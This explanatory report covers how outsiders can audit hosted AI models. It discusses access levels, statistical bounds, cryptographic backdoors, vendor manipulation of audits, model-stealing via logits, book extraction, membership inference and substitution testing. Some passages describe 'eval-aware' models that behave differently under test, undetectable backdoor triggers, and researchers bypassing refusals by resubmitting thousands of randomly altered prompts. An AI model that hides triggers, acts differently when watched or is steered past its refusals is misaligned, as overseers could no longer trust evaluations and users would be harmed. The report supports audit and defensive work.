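# Auditing Hosted Proprietary AI Models from Outside the Vendor: Limits of Access and Talent

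## Hosted models, outside testers and the levels of access

A hosted proprietary AI model runs on the servers of the company that built it, the vendor. Customers send it text over the internet and get text back, either through a chat page or through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. The vendor keeps everything else, including the code, the training data and the weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all reach customers this way. An organisation that builds its own product on such a model is a deployer. An outside tester is anyone who examines the model without working for the vendor, and the job is difficult mostly because the tester can see so little of the system.

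A hospital group about to buy a hosted model for its clinicians might ask how often the model gives unsafe dosing advice, whether the vendor trained it on the group's own patient records, and whether some hidden condition, such as a phrase, a date or a type of user, changes how it behaves. These questions require very different evidence.

### What lies between a question and the weights

A clinician's question passes through other software before it reaches the model's weights. The deployer's software may first look up documents and attach them, a step known as retrieval. A system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally never sees, goes in front of the question. Smaller models called classifiers screen the text for forbidden subjects, and a router may choose which of several models will answer. The chosen model may then write pages of intermediate reasoning, called its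 chain-of-thought, of which the user often sees only a summary or nothing. Another filter can check the answer before the user sees it.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers that watch for certain biology tasks. When one fires, the system re-routes the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. For Anthropic's Opus models, the company's help pages add that the checks cover memory, files and search results as well as the user's message, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, a guide for developers, lists attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking among the things the checks block. It also notes that benign technical work sometimes triggers them, which matters for hospitals because their ordinary questions are close to the guarded subjects.

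Any of these parts can change after release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes by layer. Some alter the model itself, through further training or quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. Others alter the system around it (prompts, classifiers, retrieval, routing, the computing budget for each answer) or create differences between the chat page and the API. An update is "silent" when it materially affects behaviour and the vendor does not disclose it. Abraham and Bucknall scored the public documentation of nine vendors. All nine labelled their model versions, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering through the API was the one in the published safety evaluation, and none disclosed in its API responses which route a request had taken. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model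 behind it went through ten documented releases. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence afterwards. The scorecard measures disclosure, so it does not estimate how often silent changes happen.

Vendors do announce some changes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the company trained a new classifier after someone found a way around the old one, and added it to a model already on sale under the same name. When a request falls back to another model, Anthropic notifies the user and labels the answer with the model that produced it. This is useful, but users have to trust that the vendor's label is correct. Abraham and Bucknall make the same complaint about the model name in an API response, which the public has no way to verify. Buyers who go through a reseller have further reason for doubt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a paper on gateways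 that sell several vendors' models through one endpoint, cites measurements of silent downgrades and switched models.

Now suppose the hospital's trial system recommends ten times the right dose for a child. The weights may encode a wrong figure, or retrieval may have pulled in an outdated guideline. A classifier may have reacted to something in the attached patient file, causing the router to pass the request to a weaker model. The vendor may have changed the system prompt last night. Any of these can produce the same answer. Repeating the question is of limited help, because models choose their words partly at random and the answers vary anyway. A tester can reduce the randomness, but runs stay comparable only while the same version is in service. To tell the possible causes apart, someone has to vary one part of the system while holding the others fixed. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024)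 point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study a filter apart from the rest of the system.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through an invented case in which a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Possible causes include poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the retrieval store, a malicious instruction hidden in some input, a model update and a weak permission check. The firm can examine its own logs and documents but not the model. The vendor can examine the training data. An outside regulator has little besides the harmful outputs and can reach only a low-confidence conclusion.

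### Audits, evaluations, red teams and penetration tests

People use the words "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. Running a thousand dosing questions and counting the bad answers is an evaluation. An audit is wider and more formal: a qualified party checks stated claims, or compliance with a standard, against evidence. If the vendor tells the hospital that it never trains on customer data, an auditor would want the data records behind that statement, because dosing questions could not verify it.

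In red teaming, people or programs act as attackers and look for inputs that make the model misbehave. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but an unsuccessful one proves much less because the result depends heavily on the team's skill. Penetration testing is an older practice from computer security in which testers, with the owner's permission, try to break into a network or application, often by combining several small weaknesses. A penetration test of the vendor might find a way to steal the weights and still leave the hospital knowing nothing about the model's medical advice.

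### Four levels of access

Casper and colleagues took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and added a fourth, outside-the-box. Brundage and colleagues use the same four terms. In the table, activations are the intermediate values that a model computes while it processes an input, and gradients measure how a small change in one value would change the result.

| Level | What the tester can reach | What becomes possible |
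|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated search for bad inputs, attacks developed on other models |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internals, such as output probabilities or selected activations | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | All weights, activations and architecture | Attacks guided by gradients, study of the model's internal mechanisms, unrestricted fine-tuning (further training) |
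| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, logs, internal test results, staff | Checks on data and methods, and better-aimed tests of every other kind |

White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, so a tester could have the model's weights without seeing the training data, or read the vendor's documents without querying the model. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the tester can run any analysis on the model through an interface while the weights stay on the vendor's machines.

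Authors define the levels of access differently. Brundage and colleagues class a view of the chain-of-thought as grey-box, whereas Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that it sometimes comes with black-box access. Casper and colleagues count custom fine-tuning as white-box access, while the Brundage table puts it under outside-the-box. The Brundage glossary includes training data in white-box access, but the table does not. A list of what the tester received is therefore more useful than the label. Dehghantanha and Homayoun differ most from the others, using "grey-box" to mean a deployer's own logs, prompts and retrieval store, with no view inside the model. In this report, "grey-box" always refers to internals of the model, so a hospital that holds only its own logs has black-box access.

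Answering the dosing question takes black-box access and a lot of work. The group would write realistic questions, send them through the same service its clinicians will use, and have pharmacists judge the answers. It should leave the filters and system prompt on, because patients' care will depend on the whole system, not just the model's weights. The result depends on the choice of questions, and a change to any part of the system can make it out of date.

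Whether the vendor trained on the group's records is an outside-the-box question. In the scheme of Casper and colleagues, even unrestricted access to the weights does not let an auditor evaluate the training data. The weights carry statistical traces of the training text but no list of its sources. Outputs may provide hints, for instance if the model reproduces a passage from a discharge letter. A direct answer requires access to the data, or someone at the vendor who can search it. Without either, the hospital gets an attestation, a formal statement that it has to take on trust.

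The hidden condition is the hardest of the three to find. If training has planted it in the weights, researchers call it a backdoor, and a tester with black-box access finds it only by happening to send the trigger. No finite number of queries can rule out a backdoor without further assumptions. White-box access allows other methods. Casper and colleagues discuss attacks on a model's activations, where some faults are easier to find than in the input text. They also give an example about flattery, in which a tester worries that a model adjusts its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier can recover the user's politics from the model's activations, that is stronger evidence against the behaviour than many harmless-looking conversations. They admit that such methods are imperfect and that a thorough analysis of a large model is not yet possible. The condition may also be in the router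 or the system prompt, where even a perfect reading of the weights would miss it, so answering the hospital's third question requires white-box access to the model and outside-the-box access to the system around it.

### Who tests from outside, and what they get

Independent researchers usually have the same access as any paying customer. They are also bound by the vendor's terms of service, and Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine vendors either restrict benchmarking outright or forbid competitive uses in language broad enough to cover it. Deployers like the hospital group have the same access to the model, plus their own logs and whatever they can negotiate into the contract. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, both non-profits, work by agreement with the vendor and sometimes see a model before release. So do two public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute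 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

On paper the last two groups do fairly well. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, list grey-box access as typical for trusted third parties, and grey- or white-box access for regulators. The survey of actual practice by Brundage and colleagues, which runs to the end of 2025, is much less generous. Most evaluators had public access only. The deepest arrangements the survey found amounted to API testing, some non-public documents, a view of the chain-of-thought, one staff interview, versions of the model trained not to refuse, and private attestations on particular points. Evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or model internals. (Embedded evaluators, who work inside the vendor, are a separate case.)

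Outside testers also get little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage and colleagues list other problems: very low query limits, mid-test updates that spoil earlier results, and vendors that substitute a weaker or quantized model at busy times without notice.

### Why vendors withhold more

Vendors have some good reasons to limit access. Anyone who copies the weights has the product and can remove its safeguards with a modest amount of further training. Partial access also leaks information. Charnock and colleagues cite work that recovered details of a model's size and architecture from output probabilities alone, and they warn that a tester who learns where the safety classifiers fail holds information an attacker would want. Evaluators who serve several vendors may unintentionally carry know-how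 from one to another. Training data and logs can contain other people's private information, and Brundage and colleagues mention privacy law and export controls among the legal limits on what a vendor may share. Supervising outside testers also takes staff time, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison, a practice borrowed from other industries.

Casper and colleagues accept that leaks are a danger but think that secure interfaces, supervised rooms on the vendor's premises and confidentiality contracts can reduce it to roughly the level vendors already tolerate. Their best point is that AI companies constantly recruit from one another, so an employee who changes jobs may take more know-how to a competitor than an auditor would. But they also concede that nobody has yet designed an interface that is flexible enough for rigorous auditing and reliably prevents a tester from reconstructing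 the model. Vendors also have an interest in how much access auditors get. Casper and colleagues cite Google's claim, made while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for testing by query, arguing that any informative audit needs at least black-box access. Queries are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model and expose fewer of the vendor's secrets, and the answers are direct evidence of how the system behaves in use. That evidence is most of what a tester could want for the hospital's dosing question.

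## What queries alone can prove

Suppose the hospital group sends the model 3,000 dosing questions and its pharmacists find nothing unsafe in the answers. The failure rate could still be above zero, but the result puts an upper limit on it that takes only a few lines of arithmetic to calculate.

### The ceiling from a clean test

Let p be the model's true failure rate, the share of questions that get an unsafe answer. A single question then gets a safe answer with probability 1 − p. If the n test questions are independent of one another, all n answers are safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The ceiling is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only one time in twenty:

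(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the test would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time, which is why statisticians call 3/n the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. (For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6.) In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the formula, for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular adverse event in their own patients.

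If all 3,000 answers are clean, the ceiling on the rate of unsafe answers is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would give 1,000 unsafe answers daily and still pass this test about one time in twenty. Lowering the ceiling to one unsafe answer a day would take three million clean answers. One pharmacist, checking an answer a minute, would need about 25 years of full-time work to review them.

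The 1,000 is an upper limit, so it makes a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that 95% limits can cause problems when people reuse them in later calculations, such as a hospital's budget for incidents. A Bayesian statistician would instead combine the test result with a prior, a statement of which failure rates seemed plausible beforehand. But the estimate depends on which prior is used, and two standard priors, both meant to express ignorance, give 333 and 167 expected failures a day from the same clean test. The paper recommends putting real knowledge into the prior, which for the hospital might be the record of similar models.

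Drug regulators use the 3/n rule for side effects that nobody in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as one age group. If 150 of the hospital's 3,000 questions concern children, finding no failures shows only that the failure rate on those questions is below 3/150, or 2%.

### Where the ceiling gives way

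The derivation assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the questions clinicians will ask. Pharmacists writing at a desk tend to produce complete, correctly spelled questions about drugs they know to be dangerous, while a tired doctor types half a sentence and pastes in a patient file. Casper and colleagues point out that the way testers design the inputs biases the results of any query-based test. Once the hospital has its own logs, sampling questions from them would help a good deal.

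The ceiling on the rate of unsafe answers also assumes that the queries are independent. If the group writes 100 questions and rewords each one 30 times, it has 3,000 queries, but if the model treats every rewording alike, only 100 of them are independent and the ceiling is 3%. The pharmacists must also judge the answers correctly. If they miss one unsafe answer in five, the ceiling rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, which is tolerable. But if they share a mistaken belief about some drug, no number of questions about it will reveal the problem.

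Rare triggers are much harder to find. If a model gives unsafe answers whenever the prompt contains one particular eight-digit number, there are 100 million possibilities, so a million random guesses have about a 1% chance of hitting the right one, even if the tester knows that the trigger has eight digits. The 3/n rule still holds, so after a million clean guesses, the failure rate on prompts with a random eight-digit number is below three in a million. But that rate is an average, and someone who knows the number can make the model fail every time.

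The ceiling also applies only to the system that answered during the test. The vendor may change that system the following week without announcing it.

The system may also behave differently under test. A vendor could recognise the tester's account, or notice 3,000 tidy dosing questions arriving in one afternoon, and route the questions to its best model. The model itself may respond differently to text that looks like a test. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) call such models "eval-aware". In either case, the clean result puts an upper bound on the failure rate only under test conditions, not on the ward. The hospital can make the test harder to spot by sending its questions from ordinary clinical accounts, mixed in with real traffic, but it will not know whether that worked.

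### Backdoors that no query will find

An auditor could in principle find an eight-digit trigger by trying all 100 million combinations. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest builder can plant a backdoor that is much harder to find. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loan applications. The firm wants to be able to secretly sell approvals.

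The construction uses digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. A secret key lets its holder sign any message, and a second key lets anyone check a signature but does not help them produce one. The firm builds the checking routine into the classifier, where it treats part of every application, such as the last digits of some numbers, as a possible signature on the rest. Ordinary applications do not contain a valid signature, so the classifier decides them as usual. When the firm uses its secret key to change those digits into a valid signature, the routine determines the decision instead.

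Nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one application on which the doctored classifier and the honest one disagree. This holds for any query strategy that a computer could carry out in reasonable time. Seeing examples of doctored applications does not help anyone without the key make a new one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

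The theorem is about what a malicious builder of a classifier could do, and it isn't evidence that any vendor has done it. It seems to extend fairly easily to hosted chat models, because the checking routine doesn't have to be inside a neural network. A vendor could run it as a few lines of ordinary code in front of the model, where an outside tester would never see it.

Access to the weights might help against the signature construction, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checking routine from someone who inspects the model. They also built backdoors that stay hidden even from a tester with the full weights and the training data, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. They proved this for just two simple kinds of network, one built on random Fourier features and one with a single hidden layer, and the proofs further assume that certain mathematical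 problems are hard. They left open whether these backdoors survive the additional training that real networks usually go through.

The outlook is more hopeful for backdoors that enter through poisoned training data, such as bad examples that a stranger has left on the web. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers the case where the secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on the poisoned examples, so the model has to learn the rule from them during training. A defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot have a rule that is easy to install and infeasible to recover. Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agree with the proof. This does little to help the hospital, because the defender in the proof has the model's weights and a set of known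 triggers, and a customer of a hosted model has neither. The proof also does not cover a vendor that writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

### A vendor that can rearrange its answers

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about a vendor that can change its model after an audit, rather than one that hides a trigger in it. The auditor wants to know whether a yes-or-no model treats two groups alike, and measures the difference between the shares of each group that get a yes. (Equal shares are called demographic parity.) The auditor sends some queries and records the answers. The vendor may then swap in any other model of the type it has declared, as long as the new one gives the same answers to those queries, because the auditor could detect a change by asking them again.

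How far could the gap move after such a swap? Godinot and colleagues take the largest difference in the gap between any two models that fit the recorded answers. For a model type flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers at all, they prove that this equals

2 − (share of group 1 queried + share of group 2 queried)

The gap can run from −1, when everyone in one group gets a no and everyone in the other gets a yes, to +1 in the opposite case, a range of 2. An auditor who has queried a tenth of each group is left with a range of 1.8, regardless of which people were chosen. With a model this flexible, the auditor learns nothing about one applicant from the answer for another, so no method of picking queries can beat picking them at random.

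Few real models can fit every possible pattern, but the paper extends the result to models that can fit any sample up to a certain size and stay accurate elsewhere, as large neural networks often can. It also reports tests on three small datasets, with audits covering 10% of the data. Simple linear models left the vendor very little room on the two larger datasets. More flexible models left more, and the most flexible came close to the full range of 2 on two of the three datasets.

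These results cover only yes-or-no answers, two groups and a fixed list of possible inputs. Free text plausibly makes auditing harder, because a chat model words its answers partly at random and the auditor cannot require the vendor to reproduce an answer exactly, but the paper does not prove this. Random sampling remains useful despite the theorem, as long as the vendor cannot pick out the auditor's queries. A random sample measures the model that answered it, and a new random sample next month will measure any replacement.

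*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes hiding the test queries from the vendor. The auditor draws them at random from a much larger set of candidate queries, and a protocol keeps the vendor from learning which were chosen. In an ordinary audit, a vendor can cheat on a fairness test by altering its answers to the test queries alone. Under this protocol, it has to improve fairness across the whole candidate set to be likely to pass, which is roughly what the auditor wants, and the work grows with the size of the set. The vendor can still answer inputs outside the set however it likes.

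### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that queries can reveal a model's failures but can never prove that it has none. A developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain a fault does not help, because the reasons language models give for their answers tend not to match how they reached them. Even attacks that use only queries often depend on deeper access to another model. Researchers computed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using the weights of an open model, then tried them on the closed ones.

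Queries guarantee nothing without additional assumptions, but this is a weaker objection than it seems, because the same is true of drug trials and every other kind of sampling. The hospital's dosing test needs assumptions about its questions, its pharmacists and the vendor's good faith, and the hospital has a fair amount of control over the first two. That may be enough to support a claim about an average rate, but queries cannot show that a model has no backdoor, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved.

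*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that an auditor who has read all the documents about a model still needs to query it to learn how it behaves. The same training data, training method or architecture can produce many different models, depending on the settings and even on the random starting point. The paper agrees that queries are not always sufficient, since they reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or practices. It mentions Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. Its own data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021, but an auditor who had seen the ranking formula could have asked about the weight years earlier.

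The paper's most useful proposal is to treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption and gives it up only if the evidence is strong enough, so the choice of presumption determines who has to produce the evidence. Suppose the hospital's limit is a failure rate of 0.1%. If it presumes the model is unsafe, 3,000 clean answers are just enough to reject that presumption at the usual 5% level, and a vendor that wants the contract has good reason to help with a large test. If it presumes the model is safe, it needs at least seven failures in 3,000 to conclude otherwise, and a vendor that permits only 100 queries will almost certainly pass. With one to six failures in 3,000, the hospital can reject neither presumption, and, as the paper points out, a statistical test can never confirm one. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires "statistically significant"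 bias audits but does not specify which presumption applies.

Repeated testing reduces this confidence. If the hospital runs the test every month on a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, and the chance of at least one wrong pass over a year is about 46%. According to the paper, reusing test data also invalidates the statistics, so each month needs new questions.

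The paper's defence of queries goes too far in one place. It says human hiring managers can lie about how they choose candidates, whereas black-box results from AI systems "are guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". A few pages later, it lists manipulation by the developer as an unsolved problem. The guarantee holds only if the vendor serves everyone the same model it served the auditor, which queries cannot establish.

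With that correction, the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both argue that the depth of access should depend on the claim under test. Goyal and colleagues have since found experimentally that the value of deeper access varies a lot between audit tasks.

### Claims that queries do settle

One counterexample disproves a claim that a model never does something. If the vendor says that its model never recommends more than the maximum dose of a drug, and the hospital has a dated record of the model doing so, the claim is false. This finding does not depend on random sampling or the vendor's good faith, and it is more damning if the vendor treats testers better than other customers. However, it applies to the service as a whole and does not show which part produced the dose.

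Queries can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. For example, a tester who gets a model to write a working attack program has shown that it can do so. If the model doesn't produce one, it may lack the skill, it may have refused, or the tester may have prompted it badly.

Queries can also show which of two models fails more often. If the hospital puts the same 3,000 questions to two vendors' models and one fails 40 times while the other fails four times, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The questions may be unrepresentative, but both models get the same ones, so the ranking is usually more reliable than either failure rate. Auditors can also use queries to estimate rates by group, which is why *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* doubts that the New York law needs anything stronger than black-box access. The law regulates a hiring tool's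 outcomes, not its reasoning, and an auditor can estimate outcomes from a decent sample of applicants.

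## What outsiders have inferred from live services

Marking a hosted model's answers right or wrong uses only part of the information in its outputs, which also contain clues about the model's size, its training text and which model is answering. Researchers have used all three kinds of clue to study commercial services.

### Measuring a model's width

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens, but the model computes all of those scores from a much shorter list of numbers, its summary of the text so far. The length of that list is the model's width, often a few thousand. The last layer multiplies the list, h, by a fixed table of weights, W:

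scores = W × h

If the width is 4,096, W has 4,096 columns, and every set of 100,000 scores is a weighted sum of those columns. When someone collects the scores for many different prompts, each of the first 4,096 sets adds something new, and every later set is a combination of earlier ones. The number of sets that add something new is therefore the width. Converting scores into probabilities doesn't hide the pattern, because the logarithm of each probability is the score minus the same constant for the whole set.

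No vendor returned the full set of token scores, but until early 2024 several returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise the score of any token, a setting called logit bias. Together, these features were enough to reconstruct the remaining scores. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. They measured widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for a dollar or two each. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For under $20, the team also recovered the whole final layer of ada and babbage, up to a transformation that queries cannot resolve. They saw no obvious way to reach any deeper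 layer.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated a width between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs can only make a model look wider. From this they guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters per token, though they noted that the total could be much larger. These guesses are reasonable, but Carlini and colleagues knew their own numbers were right because somebody at OpenAI checked them. A vendor could also distort the measurement. Carlini and colleagues describe a way of padding the last layer that makes GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal width of 768, look 1,024 wide.

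OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, so both papers describe the services as they were before those changes. Finlayson and colleagues had argued for leaving the access open. The set of columns works as a signature for a model, and on Pythia, an open model, it distinguished one saved stage of training from the next. If the scores changed but the signature did not, a customer could infer that the vendor had edited a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the signature changed too, the vendor had probably retrained the whole model. This could help a hospital find out why last week's dosing advice differs from today's.

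*What do your logits know?* (2026) examines what information still leaks from more limited outputs. Using only the 20 highest scores, its classifiers could predict many attributes not asked about in the query, with above-chance accuracy from as few as 100 examples. Above-chance accuracy is a low standard, but the result suggests that returning fewer scores hides less than a vendor might expect.

### Recovering memorised books

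Models memorise parts of their training text, and users can sometimes extract those parts. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four hosted models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening sentence or two of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more without supplying any other text from the book. To avoid counting coincidences, they accepted only passages in which at least 100 words matched almost exactly.

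Researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with the original instruction. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers submitted randomly altered versions of it, 258 for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 then refused to continue after the first chapter.

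These results show what is possible but are little guide to what is typical, because the team mostly picked books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised, and mainly reported the most successful run for each. Even so, most attempts on the eleven in-copyright books recovered 10% or less. The settings also differed between models, so the percentages can't be used to rank the vendors.

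Outsiders don't have the vendors' lists of training texts, so they can only infer from probability that a model was trained on a book. A model that had never seen the text would have almost no chance of producing thousands of words of it in order from one opening sentence. Ahmed and colleagues claim only that the passages they recovered were in the training data. They claim that the whole book was included only for the four books that Claude reproduced almost completely. Such evidence could matter in court. They note that the judges in two American copyright cases remarked that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce their works to any substantial extent.

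Ahmed and colleagues told the four vendors about their finding on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface, though Ahmed and colleagues do not say that their finding was the reason. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

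### Why familiarity is not proof

Models never reproduce most of their training text word for word, so researchers have looked for subtler evidence of what a model was trained on. A model tends to assign a higher probability to the words of a text if that text was in its training set. Membership inference uses this tendency to guess whether a particular text was included.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that membership inference tests cannot prove that a large commercial model was trained on a particular text. An accuser has to show that the test would rarely flag a text the model had not trained on. Measuring that false-positive rate would require training the same model many times without the text and checking how well each copy predicts it. Outsiders do not know the rest of the training data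 or the exact method, and even one such training run would cost too much.

Researchers have tried several substitutes, such as comparing the suspect text with texts written after the model's training ended, which cannot have been in its training data. But newer texts mention newer events, so a model may assign them lower probability for that reason alone. Taking texts from just before and just after the training cut-off reduces this problem, but the test then covers only a narrow window, and the vendor may have collected that source a year before the cut-off.

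Another way to test whether a model trained on a published text is to compare that text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues challenge this test with a thought experiment. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". The published version would still be more familiar to a model that never trained on the novels, because the model would have trained on the reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles that other people wrote about Harry Potter after publication.

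Rezaei and Liu (2022) give a more practical reason for doubt in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They found that membership inference tests often flag texts or images that merely resemble training data. They imagine an outside auditor presenting such a test to a jury, and the accused company replying with a list of the test's false alarms. That reply would be easy to make about discharge letters, because hospitals write them from templates and many are alike.

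Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of evidence. The owner of a text can plant a canary, a meaningless string drawn at random from N equally likely ones, before the vendor collects the data. If the model has not trained on the canary, the real string is no more likely than any other to look familiar. So if the accuser ranks all N strings by familiarity and makes an accusation only when the real one is in the top k,

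false-positive rate ≤ k/N

and nobody has to retrain anything. A watermark, a secret statistical preference for certain words, works on a similar principle, but a hospital can hardly reword its clinical letters to carry one. Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction, provided the text is long and distinctive enough.

### The hospital's patient records

The hospital's second question was whether the vendor had trained on its records. If its testers typed the first line of a discharge letter and the model produced the next 150 words, including the ward, the dates and a consultant's unusual wording, that would be strong evidence that the letter was in the training data.

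The testers would need to rule out other explanations. The deployer's retrieval system may have fetched the letter, or an earlier conversation may have left it in the service's memory, so the test should use the API with no documents attached. The words also have to be specific to that letter, since hospitals use similar paragraphs about blood thinners. The extract would not show how the vendor got the letter, which might have come from the hospital's queries, a contractor or a leak years ago.

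If the model doesn't reproduce a discharge letter, the hospital has learned very little about whether the letter was in the training data. Models memorise only some of their training text, and Zhang and colleagues note that they are more likely to memorise repeated text. People quote Harry Potter all over the web, but a discharge letter may appear in the training data only once. The model may also have memorised the letter but refuse to recite it, or the testers may not have found the right prompt. The one chapter extracted from GPT-4.1 took more than 5,000 attempts.

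One drawback of the test is that it sends real patient text to the vendor. For models the vendor has not yet trained, the hospital could instead plant canaries, which are invented letters that each contain a random nine-digit number. There are a billion such numbers, so a model given the rest of a letter has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing the right number by coincidence within 1,000 attempts. This works only if the number appears nowhere else, and a failure to produce it would again prove nothing.

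### Checking which model is answering

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether a service runs the model it claims to run. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, then compares the two sets of answers position by position. If answers differ more between the sets than within them, the service is probably running something else.

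Gao and colleagues first tried their test on models they had altered themselves, by lowering the numerical precision or adding a watermark. With about 250 answers each from the original and altered models, and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It detected the mildest change, a reduction to 16-bit precision, much less often. When they replaced one model with another, the test detected about three-quarters of swaps between closely related Llama models and all other swaps.

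They then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A badly implemented setting could also cause a difference, so a difference does not prove a company cheated. Liang co-founded one of the companies tested, Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this and says no company saw the results before publication.

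In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a provider replaces the advertised model with another and tries to avoid detection. In most of their experiments, the substitute was a quantized copy, which is cheaper to run.

| Test | What it can detect | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on writing style | Different models, with about 98% accuracy in earlier work | About 50% accuracy on quantized copies, the same as a coin toss |
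| Asking the model what it is | Its family and developer | Details such as size are right less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt can give it a false name |
| Comparing sets of answers, as Gao and colleagues did | Quantized copies of larger models | No better than chance when only a fifth of the answers come from the copy |
| Benchmark scores | Much weaker models | A quantized Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a standard knowledge test, against 78.2% for the original |
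| Output probabilities | Even small changes to the weights | The provider can stop returning them, and small differences also arise from hardware and software |

The two papers disagree about how well comparing answers works. Cai and colleagues found that, on smaller models, the method detected quantization less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the quantized copy. The 77.4% figure isn't strictly comparable because it covers several kinds of alteration, including watermarks and much coarser quantization. Still, a buyer worried about mild quantization should expect a figure well below 77.4%. A dishonest provider can also easily recognise benchmark questions.

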